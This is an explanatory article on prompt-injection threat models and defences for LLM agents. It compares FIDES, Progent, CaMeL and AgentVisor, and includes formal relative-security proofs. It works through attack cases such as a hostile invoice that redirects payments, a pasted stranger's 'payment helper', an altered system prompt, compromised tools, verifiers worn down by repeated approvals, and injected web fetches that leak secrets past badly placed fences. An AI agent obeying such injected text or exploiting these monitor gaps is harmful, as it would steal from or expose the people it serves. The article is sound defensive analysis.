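# What prompt-injection defences do not protect against: users, system prompts, tools and verifiers

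## Prompt injection and the parts of a threat model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. An outsider writes text that reaches the model, and the model follows instructions in it that its principals did not give. A principal is a party whose instructions the model should follow, usually the application's developer or user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command.

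Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that call tools to act for a user, such as by searching a mailbox, querying a database or moving money. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight emails. One email contains text that leads the agent to look for bank statements and send them to the attacker.

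Developers have built many defences, some with strong claims about the protection they provide. Each of these claims depends on at least one assumption: that the user's message is the user's own, that nobody has altered the developer's instructions, that the tools behave as described, or that whatever checks the agent's actions does so properly. Anyone who deploys such a defence needs to know how much protection remains if an assumption is false.

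### How an agent's context comes together

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), called the context, and predicts the next token. An ordinary program around the model, called the host, assembles the context.

OpenAI documents the procedure for harmony, the format its gpt-oss models require, with an example about the weather. The host first writes a system message containing the date and some settings. It then writes a developer message containing what most people call the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation. This message also lists the tools, each with a tool description, the text describing what the tool does and how to call it. The user's question follows. The model produces some reasoning and a tool call. The host runs the call, appends the output, and sends the whole string back to the model,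 which continues from there. Reserved tokens mark where each message begins and which role it belongs to.

If instructions conflict, the system message takes priority, followed by the developer message, the user message and then tool output. Tool descriptions are part of the developer message, so they rank second. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar arrangement, in which the API builds a single system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the developer's own system prompt. If an outside company supplies a tool, the tool's description therefore has far more authority than its output, although the company controls both.

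Nothing inside the model enforces this ranking. With SQL, a developer can fix the structure of a query before inserting the user's input, so the database can never read the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a language model has no separate categories for instructions and data, and only predicts the next token. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to grammar. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no grammar that makes this possible, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

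Role markers ought to help, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how a model processes them. The researchers wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier (a probe) to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Every role had the same passages, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, processed by gpt-oss-20b. It gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as user text. The style of the passages therefore affected the probe's output much more than the markers did.

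That result comes from one conversation with one fairly small model, although Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models for user-style text marked as tool output. This is bad for defenders because the attacker controls the style of the injected text, even though the provider controls the markers. Training a model to resist injection may still help. Narisetty and colleagues argue only that defences inside the model offer no guarantee, not that they always fail.

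### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In indirect injection, the hostile text is in content that the agent reads while it works. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system can try to manipulate it by hiding an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview.

Writers define direct injection somewhat differently. Narisetty and colleagues define it by channel, as injection that arrives in the user's turn. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, defines it by person, as an adversary acting as the user and submitting a hostile request. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, but they differ when an honest user pastes in an injection that a stranger wrote. This is direct injection under the definition by channel. Under the definition by person it is neither direct, since the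 user is not an adversary, nor indirect, since the agent did not retrieve the text. The definition by channel seems more useful, because an agent generally gives everything in the user's turn the same weight, called user authority, whoever wrote it.

Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, as Willison (2024) insisted in a post on the confusion between the two terms. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a repost of his wording, defines injection as joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as trying to subvert the safety filters built into the model. A jailbreaker is typically the user, who wants output that the model's maker forbids, whereas in an injection against an agent the user is typically the victim.

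Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only if it impersonates a more privileged role. A product sold as "prompt injection protection" could therefore address either problem, and a buyer has to ask which.

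### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered the pattern behind prompt injection long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler could write debugging output to a file the user chose. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. When a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

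The compiler wrote where the user asked, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not state whose authority it was using for which file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that somebody tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user supplies a capability for the debugging file, and the company supplies one for the statistics file. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

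An agent is also a deputy, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content from a tool gains the human user's authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers could fix the compiler, but he doubts that anyone can fully fix the model, so he recommends limiting what it can do. One way to do this is with a monitor, a component outside the model that allows or denies each tool call.

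Capabilities prevent only the confusion, and someone still has to grant the right authority. If the company had mistakenly given the compiler a capability for the billing file instead of the statistics file, the compiler would have overwritten the billing records even though every check passed.

### Assets, attacker, trusted base, success

A threat model makes such dependencies explicit. It has four parts.

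The assets are what the defender wants to protect. For agents, Narisetty and colleagues list the integrity of consequential actions, such as payments and outgoing messages, and the confidentiality of the data the agent can access.

In the same paper's threat model, the attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defences work, and can keep revising the attack. The attacker cannot change the model's weights or the layer that enforces the rules.

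The trusted base is the set of components that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means only that its failure would void the guarantee, not that it has earned anyone's confidence, so a small trusted base is better than a large one. Decisions about which inputs to trust are also part of the base. *SecPO* (2026), a method for training models against injection, defines the problem on the assumption that the agent already knows which of its inputs are trusted, so a person or some software has to supply that knowledge.

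The final part of the threat model is the success criterion, which defines what counts as a successful attack. Definitions vary. In *SecPO*, an attack succeeds if the model completes the task in the injected instruction, while *AgentVisor* focuses on unauthorised tool calls. If hidden text in a document makes an agent write a misleading summary, the attack succeeds under the first criterion, but the second misses it because there is no tool call. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark, separates the injected instruction from the attack target, meaning the outcome the attacker wants, and tests whether the result meets stated violation conditions. This is sensible because attackers care about the outcome, not the wording that produced it.

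### A guarantee is a conditional

Together, the four parts give every security guarantee the same form: if certain components are sound and the attacker has only certain abilities, then a certain outcome cannot happen.

The IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* quotes the assumptions that the standards body adopted in 2003 for internet protocols. The attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel, but the computers at either end are not compromised. A protocol can be very strong under these assumptions. For example, encryption can protect a customer's banking session against someone who controls every cable between the customer and the bank. It does very little against malicious software on the customer's laptop, which its designers never claimed it would stop.

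Guarantees for agents work the same way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of defences, assumes that the attacker can write whatever the agent reads from untrusted sources, but cannot control the agent's plan, the monitor or the trusted inputs.

When a guarantee's conditions are not met, the guarantee no longer applies, but it has not been refuted. A vendor is wrong to drop the conditions and advertise an agent that nobody can hijack. A critic who alters a component that the designers explicitly trusted is also wrong to announce that the defence is broken. An attack that falls outside the conditions may still fail because another safeguard stops it, so it takes separate evidence to know whether the attack succeeds.

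### An assistant that pays invoices

For example, a company might use an agent as its finance assistant. On Friday an employee asks it to pay this week's invoices from approved suppliers. The system prompt lists those suppliers and gives the account number of the largest, a paper merchant. For the others, including a caterer, the assistant gets the account number from a supplier-lookup tool. It has two more tools, one to read the invoice mailbox and one to send payments. A monitor holds every payment until a verifier approves it. A verifier is anything that judges whether an action or input is acceptable, such as a second model, a fixed rule, a signature check or a person.

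The asset is the company's money, which should go only to approved suppliers and only for what the company owes them. The attacker can send the company an invoice containing any text. The trusted base includes the employee's message, the system prompt, the tools, the monitor and the verifier. The attack succeeds if a payment reaches the attacker's account.

Defences are built for the case where an emailed invoice in the caterer's name includes an instruction to the assistant to send the money to a new account because the caterer has changed banks. Only the invoice is hostile, so a defence can check it against other evidence. The employee did not ask for a change of account, and the lookup tool still returns the old one. The instruction also has the provenance label "untrusted" because it came from an email. A provenance label records where a piece of data came from and how far to trust it.

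Now suppose that all the invoices are honest, but the employee finds a "payment helper" on a forum and pastes it in above the request. The helper is a block of text, written by a stranger, that supposedly makes assistants better at handling invoices, but part of it redirects payments to the stranger's account. Because the employee sent it, the text is labelled "user" and carries user authority, even though the stranger wrote it. Narisetty and colleagues credit Willison with identifying that the labels are wrong at the source if someone tricks a user into pasting untrusted content. Discarding all pasted text would not solve the problem, because the employee wanted the helper's advice on invoices, just not its account number, and the context may contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

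Someone with access to the assistant's configuration could instead edit the system prompt and replace the paper merchant's account number with their own. Only the digits change, so there is no suspicious passage to detect, and the assistant follows its standing instructions exactly. The merchant's genuine invoice, which shows the correct number, now contradicts the system prompt, so a defence that looks for such contradictions would mistake the invoice for the attack.

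The supplier-lookup tool could also be the problem, perhaps because an outside firm runs it or an attacker has taken it over. The assistant requests the caterer's account number and the tool returns the attacker's. The output contains no instruction, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would send the money to the wrong account. The model has to get the number from somewhere, and the developer chose this tool. Surapani and colleagues note that a tool is both something the agent needs authorisation to use and a possible source of untrusted content.

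In the remaining case, the employee's message, the system prompt and the tools are all sound, and the caterer's invoice is again hostile. The assistant follows the invoice and requests a payment to the new account. The monitor correctly holds the payment, but the verifier approves it. Perhaps the verifier is a second model that accepts the story about the change of bank, or a clerk who has already approved forty payments that afternoon. Narisetty and colleagues warn about the clerk, since asking people to endorse actions lets the attacker target their judgement and wears them down through repeated approvals. The attacker has done nothing that the threat model rules out. The mistake was to assume a sound verifier. Its approval of the payment is a false accept, and the opposite error, refusing a payment that the company really owes, is a false reject. Refusing every payment would eliminate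 false accepts, but it would also falsely reject every payment the company owes its suppliers.

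## What published defences assume and exclude

Most papers that propose a defence against prompt injection include a threat model, which is good evidence of what the authors claim, but not of whether their assumptions hold in use. For example, readers cannot learn from such a paper whether the staff of a particular company paste in text from strangers.

The assumptions a defence must make depend mostly on how it works. Some defences try to improve the model's judgement or screen what it reads, while others limit what the agent can do after it reads something hostile.

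### Training, detectors and auditors

Training the model is the most direct approach. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) summarises several versions. An instruction hierarchy teaches a model to ignore instructions from less privileged sources. StruQ separates the prompt from the data in a structured query and fine-tunes the model to treat them separately. SecAlign teaches the same separation through preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one.

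Like SecPO, these methods rely on something else to identify the source of each piece of text for the model, so even a perfectly trained model would obey a stranger's text if it appeared in the user's turn. They also depend on the model applying what it learned, since nothing outside the model checks that it does.

Detectors look at the text itself. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that existing tools combine hand-written patterns, classifiers trained on examples of attacks, and searches for similar known attacks. The paper's own detector, prompt-shield, adds less common methods. One looks for abrupt changes in writing style, and another adapts a technique for comparing genetic sequences so that it can recognise a known attack after someone has swapped in synonyms.

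A detector can work regardless of who wrote a passage, so it can also screen the user's message. However, the attack has to be recognisable from its text. With only its hand-written patterns switched on, prompt-shield caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without such wording.

*AgentVisor* uses an auditor, the visor, to judge the agent's actions. The visor receives the system prompt, the user's request, a cleaned history and the proposed tool call, but never the raw web pages or emails. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient match the request. If a check fails, the visor explains the problem and the agent revises the call once. The revised call runs without a second audit, so the defence relies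 on the visor to spot the problem and on the agent to accept the correction.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which tracks where data came from rather than trying to recognise attacks. Every piece of data has an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can be "public", "secret" or a list of permitted readers.

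In FIDES, combined data takes the stricter label, so anything derived from both a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. A language model's output takes the combined label of everything in its context, because FIDES cannot precisely trace which inputs affected it.

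Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

Under these rules alone, an agent that read one outside email could not pay anyone, because its whole context would become untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. The model can pass a name to a tool, and FIDES fills in the value when it makes the call. When a task depends on the content of a variable, a second model with no tools can read it and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A hostile email can still cause a false answer, but a yes-or-no answer is too short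 to contain an instruction.

Suppose the finance assistant from the previous section runs on FIDES, and the caterer's invoice contains an instruction to pay a new account. The main model never sees the instruction. If the new account number still ends up in a payment call, its label is "untrusted" and the policy blocks the payment. Both protections depend on the invoice getting the right label when it arrives.

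Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that it had released FIDES, previously only a research system, in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents.

### Progent: permissions for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the agent to the tool calls its task needs. Each policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments, such as allowing payments only to one account. A program checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Prohibitions take precedence over permissions.

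A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A change is a narrowing if the new policy allows no calls that the old one did not. Otherwise it is an expansion. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, determines which kind each change is. Narrowings take effect automatically, but expansions need approval. Shi and colleagues use the term "monotonic confinement" for the guarantee that the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval.

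In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks the agent to summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack, which requires permission to use Slack. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email. The solver correctly classifies both permission changes as expansions, but it cannot determine which one the user would want. The approver, which can be a person or a preset rule, makes that decision.

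The paper's main result comes from a setting in which this guarantee did not restrict permissions, because the approver accepted every expansion to simulate a careless user. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The attack success rate, here the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. With the first policy alone and no updates, the rate was 2.5%. These are good results, but they came from the language model writing sensible policies for this benchmark and are little evidence of the solver's value.

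The scheme also depends on what the request contains. If an employee pastes a stranger's "payment helper" above their request, the model that writes the policy treats the stranger's account number as part of the task and may well write a rule that allows payments to that account. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about handwritten policies, since Progent's guarantees depend on those policies being correct and complete.

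### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how CaMeL separates planning from reading. A "privileged" language model receives the user's prompt and writes a plan as a short program. A "quarantined" model processes untrusted content and must return its answers in a fixed format. Each value has a record of where it came from and who may access it, and a policy for each tool checks these records before a call. In CaMeL, these records are called capabilities. They are not quite the capabilities Hardy proposed for the compiler, which grant a right to use something rather than describe data.

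*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classifies both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. This pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context, so malicious instructions in an invoice cannot cause CaMeL's planner to add an extra payment.

A hostile sentence in the user's own prompt has the opposite effect, because it goes straight to the planner. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, object that CaMeL assumes the first message is harmless, although phishing could trick a user into sending a message that an attacker wrote. They suggest screening the first message for suspicious links and phrases. This might help, but it would add a detector, which would make mistakes, to a system whose main attraction is that it does not need one.

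### What each threat model trusts

The table below compares eight threat models. "Trusted" means the paper calls the component trusted or benign, or assumes the attacker cannot change it. "Untrusted" means the attacker may control it. Two rows cover tests of defences: *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a benchmark that compares six classes of defence, and the evaluation of Progent by Narisetty and colleagues. The CaMeL row follows Tallam and Miller's account, so "not stated" there refers to their account, not the original paper.

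| Defence or test | User | System prompt | Tool description | Tool output | Tool code | Monitor or verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | trusted | trusted | trusted | untrusted if the data's source is | not stated | not stated |
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | trusted | trusted | not stated | untrusted | not stated | not stated |
| CaMeL (Tallam and Miller) | trusted | not stated | not stated | untrusted | not stated | not stated |
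| *AgentVisor* | untrusted in direct injection, trusted in indirect | trusted | not stated | untrusted | trusted | trusted |
| prompt-shield (Munirathinam) | untrusted | trusted | not stated | untrusted | not stated | not stated |
| Monitors tested by Aljumaily and colleagues | trusted | not stated | not stated | untrusted | trusted | trusted |
| AgentSecBench (Alpay and Alpay) | trusted | trusted | not stated | untrusted | not stated | trusted |
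| Test of Progent (Narisetty and colleagues) | trusted | trusted | not stated | untrusted | not stated | trusted |

Six of the eight defences assume the user is trustworthy, although Narisetty and colleagues add that this assumption can be wrong. None of them allows for an attacker who can change the system prompt. Shi and colleagues justify this by arguing that real agents are usually a black box to outsiders. That is reasonable when the attacker is a stranger who sends an invoice, but it does not cover an employee who can edit the assistant's configuration.

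Only FIDES's threat model mentions tool descriptions. The gap is surprising because the formats in the previous section give a tool's description more authority than the user's message. A defence with a blank cell may still work against a hostile description, but a buyer cannot assume that its claim covers one.

Progent relies on an assumption that its threat model leaves out. Shi and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the model sees only trusted content, including the list of tools, when it creates the first policy. They also tested Progent on ASB, a benchmark in which some tools belong to the attacker. The attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful tools.

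The blanks in the last column matter less, since any defence that relies on a monitor has to assume that the attacker cannot rewrite it. But a monitor that the attacker cannot rewrite may still let attacks through. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote four monitors, all of which the table would label "trusted", and checked how many of 33 working attack variants each would let through. A simple list of allowed tools let through 27, naive checks on the arguments 18, more careful checks 6, and a monitor that granted permissions for the specific task 1.

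The threat models also differ on whether the agent's own model is trusted, which the table has no column for. Costa and colleagues count the language models as part of the trusted configuration. Aljumaily and colleagues, in their hardest case, assume a fully compromised model that always obeys the attacker, and rely entirely on the components around it for protection.

### What "untrusted tools" usually means

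In these papers, the statement that "tools are untrusted" usually refers to a tool's output rather than its description or code. *AgentVisor* assumes an attacker who can plant text in a web page or email that the agent retrieves, but cannot change the tool that retrieves it. Munirathinam's attacker can shape a tool's response by compromising the data source behind it, but the tool itself still works as intended.

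FIDES labels a tool's output as trusted or untrusted depending on its source. Costa and colleagues give a search of a corporate database as an example of a tool that returns trusted data. A developer could easily put the finance assistant's supplier-lookup tool in the same category. If an attacker then took over the tool, the false account number would be labelled trusted and the payment would satisfy the policy.

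Hostile code is a harder problem. FIDES labels a tool's result by combining the labels of the call, its arguments and the stored data that the tool may read. The label is correct only if FIDES has a complete record of what the tool reads. A tool that secretly read another source, or fabricated its result, would return data with the wrong label.

A tool's code also determines what a call does. A monitor can correctly approve a request to pay the caterer £400, but if an attacker runs the payment tool, the money can still go somewhere else. Aljumaily and colleagues include tool implementations in the trusted base for all their monitors. Other designers who don't say whether they trust the tools probably need the same assumption, because checking a request cannot reveal what a malicious program will do with it.

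### Who assigns the labels

Information-flow control reliably carries labels from one place to another, but something has to assign the first label, such as a default setting, a developer's rule or an inference from the data. That source is part of the trusted base because every later check depends on the label it assigns. Narisetty and colleagues consider this step under-specified in every system they surveyed and expect it to be where real deployments fail.

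By default, FIDES labels the user's message as trusted and public, although a developer can change this. If the employee pastes in the payment helper with the stranger's account number, that text is labelled trusted too. The main model reads it directly, because FIDES hides only data with a stricter label than the context. The resulting payment call is also trusted because all its inputs were, so it passes the policy check and the money goes to the stranger. FIDES has worked as designed, and better tracking would not prevent the payment because the label was wrong from the start.

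The default confidentiality label can also be wrong. If an employee pastes in a secret contract and asks for advice on it, the contract is labelled public, so the rule about permitted readers does not restrict where the agent can send it.

Tallam and Miller propose a separate label for values that come from files a user uploads. Policies could then keep these values out of irreversible actions unless someone grants an exception. This seems sensible for files, because the host knows where a file begins and ends. It would not help with pasted text, which arrives as part of the user's message with no reliable boundary.

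Tests of these systems tend to avoid the problem. AgentDojo has no provenance labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This was a reasonable way to get a clear baseline, but it relied on knowing where the attacks were, which a company would not know. The results therefore show how FIDES performs when the labels are right, but not how often a developer would get them right.

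One of their banking tasks shows how subtle the choice of which data to trust can be. The user asks the agent to change their password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Transaction amounts and dates were trusted, but subject lines were not. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed. But whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so if an outsider had made that payment, they would have triggered the password change through a trusted field.

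Developers also face pressure to label too much as trusted. On the banking tasks, with no attack, a basic agent completed 98.8% without policy checks and only 37.5% with them. FIDES completed 52.5% with checks. Many of its failures were intentional, because the task was to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file made the context untrusted. A developer who wants these tasks to work can relabel the file as trusted. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to "trusted" after a prompt-injection classifier passes it, but warn that this can dilute the guarantee. If the classifier passed a malicious document, the error would undermine every later check.

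Missing labels are another risk. Narisetty and colleagues say that in the deployed form of FIDES, content left unlabelled is trusted by default. The FIDES paper describes that default only for the initial system and user messages, so it is worth checking the product before relying on either account.

### Attacks outside the claims

Most of these papers exclude some harms that can occur even if every trusted component behaves correctly, most commonly misleading text. FIDES checks its policies before tool calls and normally treats a reply to the user as harmless. If a hostile email asks for an empty summary, FIDES's quarantined model may comply, and the user may never learn what the other emails said. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not handle attacks on text output, and Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly chose not to address them. Tallam and Miller worry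 that a document's hidden instruction could reappear in a summary, where a person might follow it.

Side channels are leaks through how a program behaves, as opposed to the data it openly sends. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number. No request contains the secret, but anyone who can read the website's access log can count the requests. Costa and colleagues exclude leaks through timing, the length of network packets and the order of tool calls. Requiring a stronger property would rule out leaks through the agent's choices, but it would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool that may write public data after calling one that may read secrets, and few useful agents could work that way.

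Progent also excludes from its scope attacks that need no extra permission, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. The finance assistant has a similar weakness because it is allowed to pay approved suppliers, and one of them could send an inflated invoice.

Aljumaily and colleagues exclude denial of service, where the attacker wants only to stop the agent from working. A strict monitor may make such attacks easier. If a malicious invoice leads the assistant to attempt forbidden calls until it gives up, the caterer does not get paid, even though the attacker steals nothing. Munirathinam excludes attacks on the supply chain and on the model's training data, which could compromise an agent before it reads its first message.

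Some exclusions depend on how a customer installs the product. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that other parties run. The proxy requires no change to the agent's code, but it does not protect calls to the agent's built-in tools, which bypass it. Progent's other mode, which developers add to the agent's code, can cover those calls.

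Exclusions also affect the reported number of successful attacks. With policy checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and reported zero. Across the systems they tested, the cases they discounted included calls that the policy had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. Discounting a blocked call is plainly right. Whether to discount the other two kinds depends on what the policy was supposed to prevent, and a customer who cares about misleading answers would count some of them as successful attacks.

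## What proofs guarantee, and on which assumptions

A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a benchmark tests a defence only against the attacks it includes. But the proof holds only in a formal model, which is a simplified description of the agent, the attacker and the software around them.

Brijesh Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* contains proofs about secrets that leak when an agent obeys injected text. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) proves that an agent's software carries out only the actions it approved. The proofs cover different harms and assume that different components can be trusted, so it matters which proof a vendor relies on.

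### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, covers agents in which a trusted planner fixes the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted, as in CaMeL. A language model then does the steps that need it, such as summarising an email. At any point it may follow an instruction in something it has read and make a tool call that is not in the plan. The monitor controls both tool calls and reads of untrusted content.

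The classical standard for such a system is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's secrets, whatever the attacker sends. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of it for a small programming language in which developers can write agents. Dongol considers noninterference too strong for many useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times would violate it, because the assistant reveals private information to anyone who asks, even though the user wants it to. Developers could list permitted disclosures instead, but they would need a new list for each task. Counting every obeyed injection as a failure would also be too strict, since an attacker who obtains the calendar by injection could have obtained it by asking for a meeting.

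Relative security compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose language model never obeys untrusted content. An agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent. The idea comes from research on processors. *Relative security* (Derrick, Dongol and Edmonds, 2025) applies it to vulnerabilities such as Spectre, in which a processor leaks data because it runs some instructions early to save time. The paper compares that processor's leaks with those of a processor that runs no instructions early.

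The definition uses three pieces of notation. For a complete run t of an agent, Sec(t) is the list of secrets the agent reads, Act(t) is the untrusted content the attacker supplies, and Obs(t) is what the attacker sees. Two runs t₁ and t₂ leak the pair of secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if:

Sec(t₁) = σ₁, Sec(t₂) = σ₂, Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) and Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂)

In other words, the attacker sent the same content both times but saw different results, and can therefore tell which secrets the agent had. Now let O be the real agent and V the reference agent. O is relatively secure with respect to V if:

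∀ t₁, t₂ ∈ Runs(O), ∀ σ₁, σ₂: leak(t₁, t₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ ∃ v₁, v₂ ∈ Runs(V): leak(v₁, v₂, σ₁, σ₂) ∧ corr(v₁, t₁) ∧ corr(v₂, t₂)

The condition corr means that two runs start with the same memory and receive the same trusted inputs. The attacker's content need not match, so the attacker may send the reference agent a different email from the one that succeeded against the real agent.

In Meeting Reply, one of Dongol's small example agents, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email is not a meeting request, but it tells the agent to send the calendar, and the agent does. The attacker could have learned the same thing from the reference agent with a genuine meeting request, so the agent is relatively secure, though this result covers only the one injected instruction in the example. In Reset Code, another of the examples, the agent also has a private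 reset code, and the injection tells it to include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent do that, so relative security fails.

The definition also allows an injection to reveal more than the agent normally would. Suppose an agent lets anyone guess a secret number and replies only "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes it send the number itself. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because an attacker could have told any two possible numbers apart by guessing one of them. A single guess would normally reveal much less than the number itself. Dongol therefore defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the attacker has to choose what to send the reference agent without knowing the secrets.

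### The fence theorem

In another example, Leaky Summariser, the agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool, Fetch, that requests web pages. An injection in the email leads the model to request a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. Alice's plan involves no web requests, so the reference agent sends nothing and the leak is entirely due to the injection.

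The monitor can prevent this with a fence, a rule that revokes certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The model can still attempt the web request, but the monitor denies it. The fence theorem generalises the example: if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool that an injection can call, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan.

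The proof matches each run of the real agent to a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, attacker content and observations. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no hostile instructions to follow. After that read, the monitor silently denies every injected call, so the call changes nothing that the attacker can see. The reference agent can wait during the denied call, and then the two agents continue together.

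The theorem assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which text the language model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. This assumption makes the result much stronger than a low attack success rate for one model. It also means that the theorem treats defences inside the model as giving no protection. In spotlighting, for example, the developer marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. This fails in PlanTERS however the text is marked, because the attacker can choose a model that ignores the marks. Real models may well respect the marks, but that has to be established by testing.

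The theorem assumes that the attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing. It also assumes that the model decides when to obey an injection on a schedule fixed in advance, regardless of any secret or the monitor's answers. Finally, it assumes that each injection is a single tool call. In the Poisoned Variable example, the injection instead runs a short program that copies a secret into a variable the plan was already going to send. The fence doesn't stop the leak, because the plan itself makes the call that sends the secret.

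The position of the fence also matters. In three more examples the plan itself revokes the Send tool, by calling a command named Lock, and only the order of the steps differs:

- Late Fence reads the email, then a secret, then calls Lock. An injection can send the secret just before the lock.
- Middle Fence reads the email, calls Lock, then reads the secret. This looks safe, but the agent's memory may already hold private data from an earlier session, and an injection can send that before the lock.
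- Early Fence calls Lock before it reads the email. It is secure against every injection that consists of a single call.

An agent that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. In Stale Loop, a new report from the user restores Send while the previous email is still in the model's context, so the model can follow instructions in the old email and send the new report. Session Loop avoids this by restoring the tool only when it starts a new session with an empty context.

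A fence can stop an agent from doing its job. For example, an agent that has to reply to an email loses the tool it needs as soon as it reads the email. Relative security does not rule this out, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Even a monitor that denies every call is relatively secure, so developers have to check separately that the agent still does its job.

Checking an agent's tools one at a time does not show that the agent is secure. Leaky Summariser is relatively secure with only the inbox or only Fetch, but leaks with both. Revoking a tool can even make a secure agent insecure. If the plan deliberately sends the attacker a secret, an injection that sends the same secret by another route adds no new leak. Once the monitor blocks the planned message, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, but the injection still does.

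### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval lets the agent use a tool after it has read untrusted content. In Tool Approval, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. Her approval permits the next use of Send, whatever the message contains. If the model follows instructions in the attacker's email after Alice approves the reply but before the agent sends it, the injected call sends her private data. That call uses up the approval, so the monitor denies Alice's reply.

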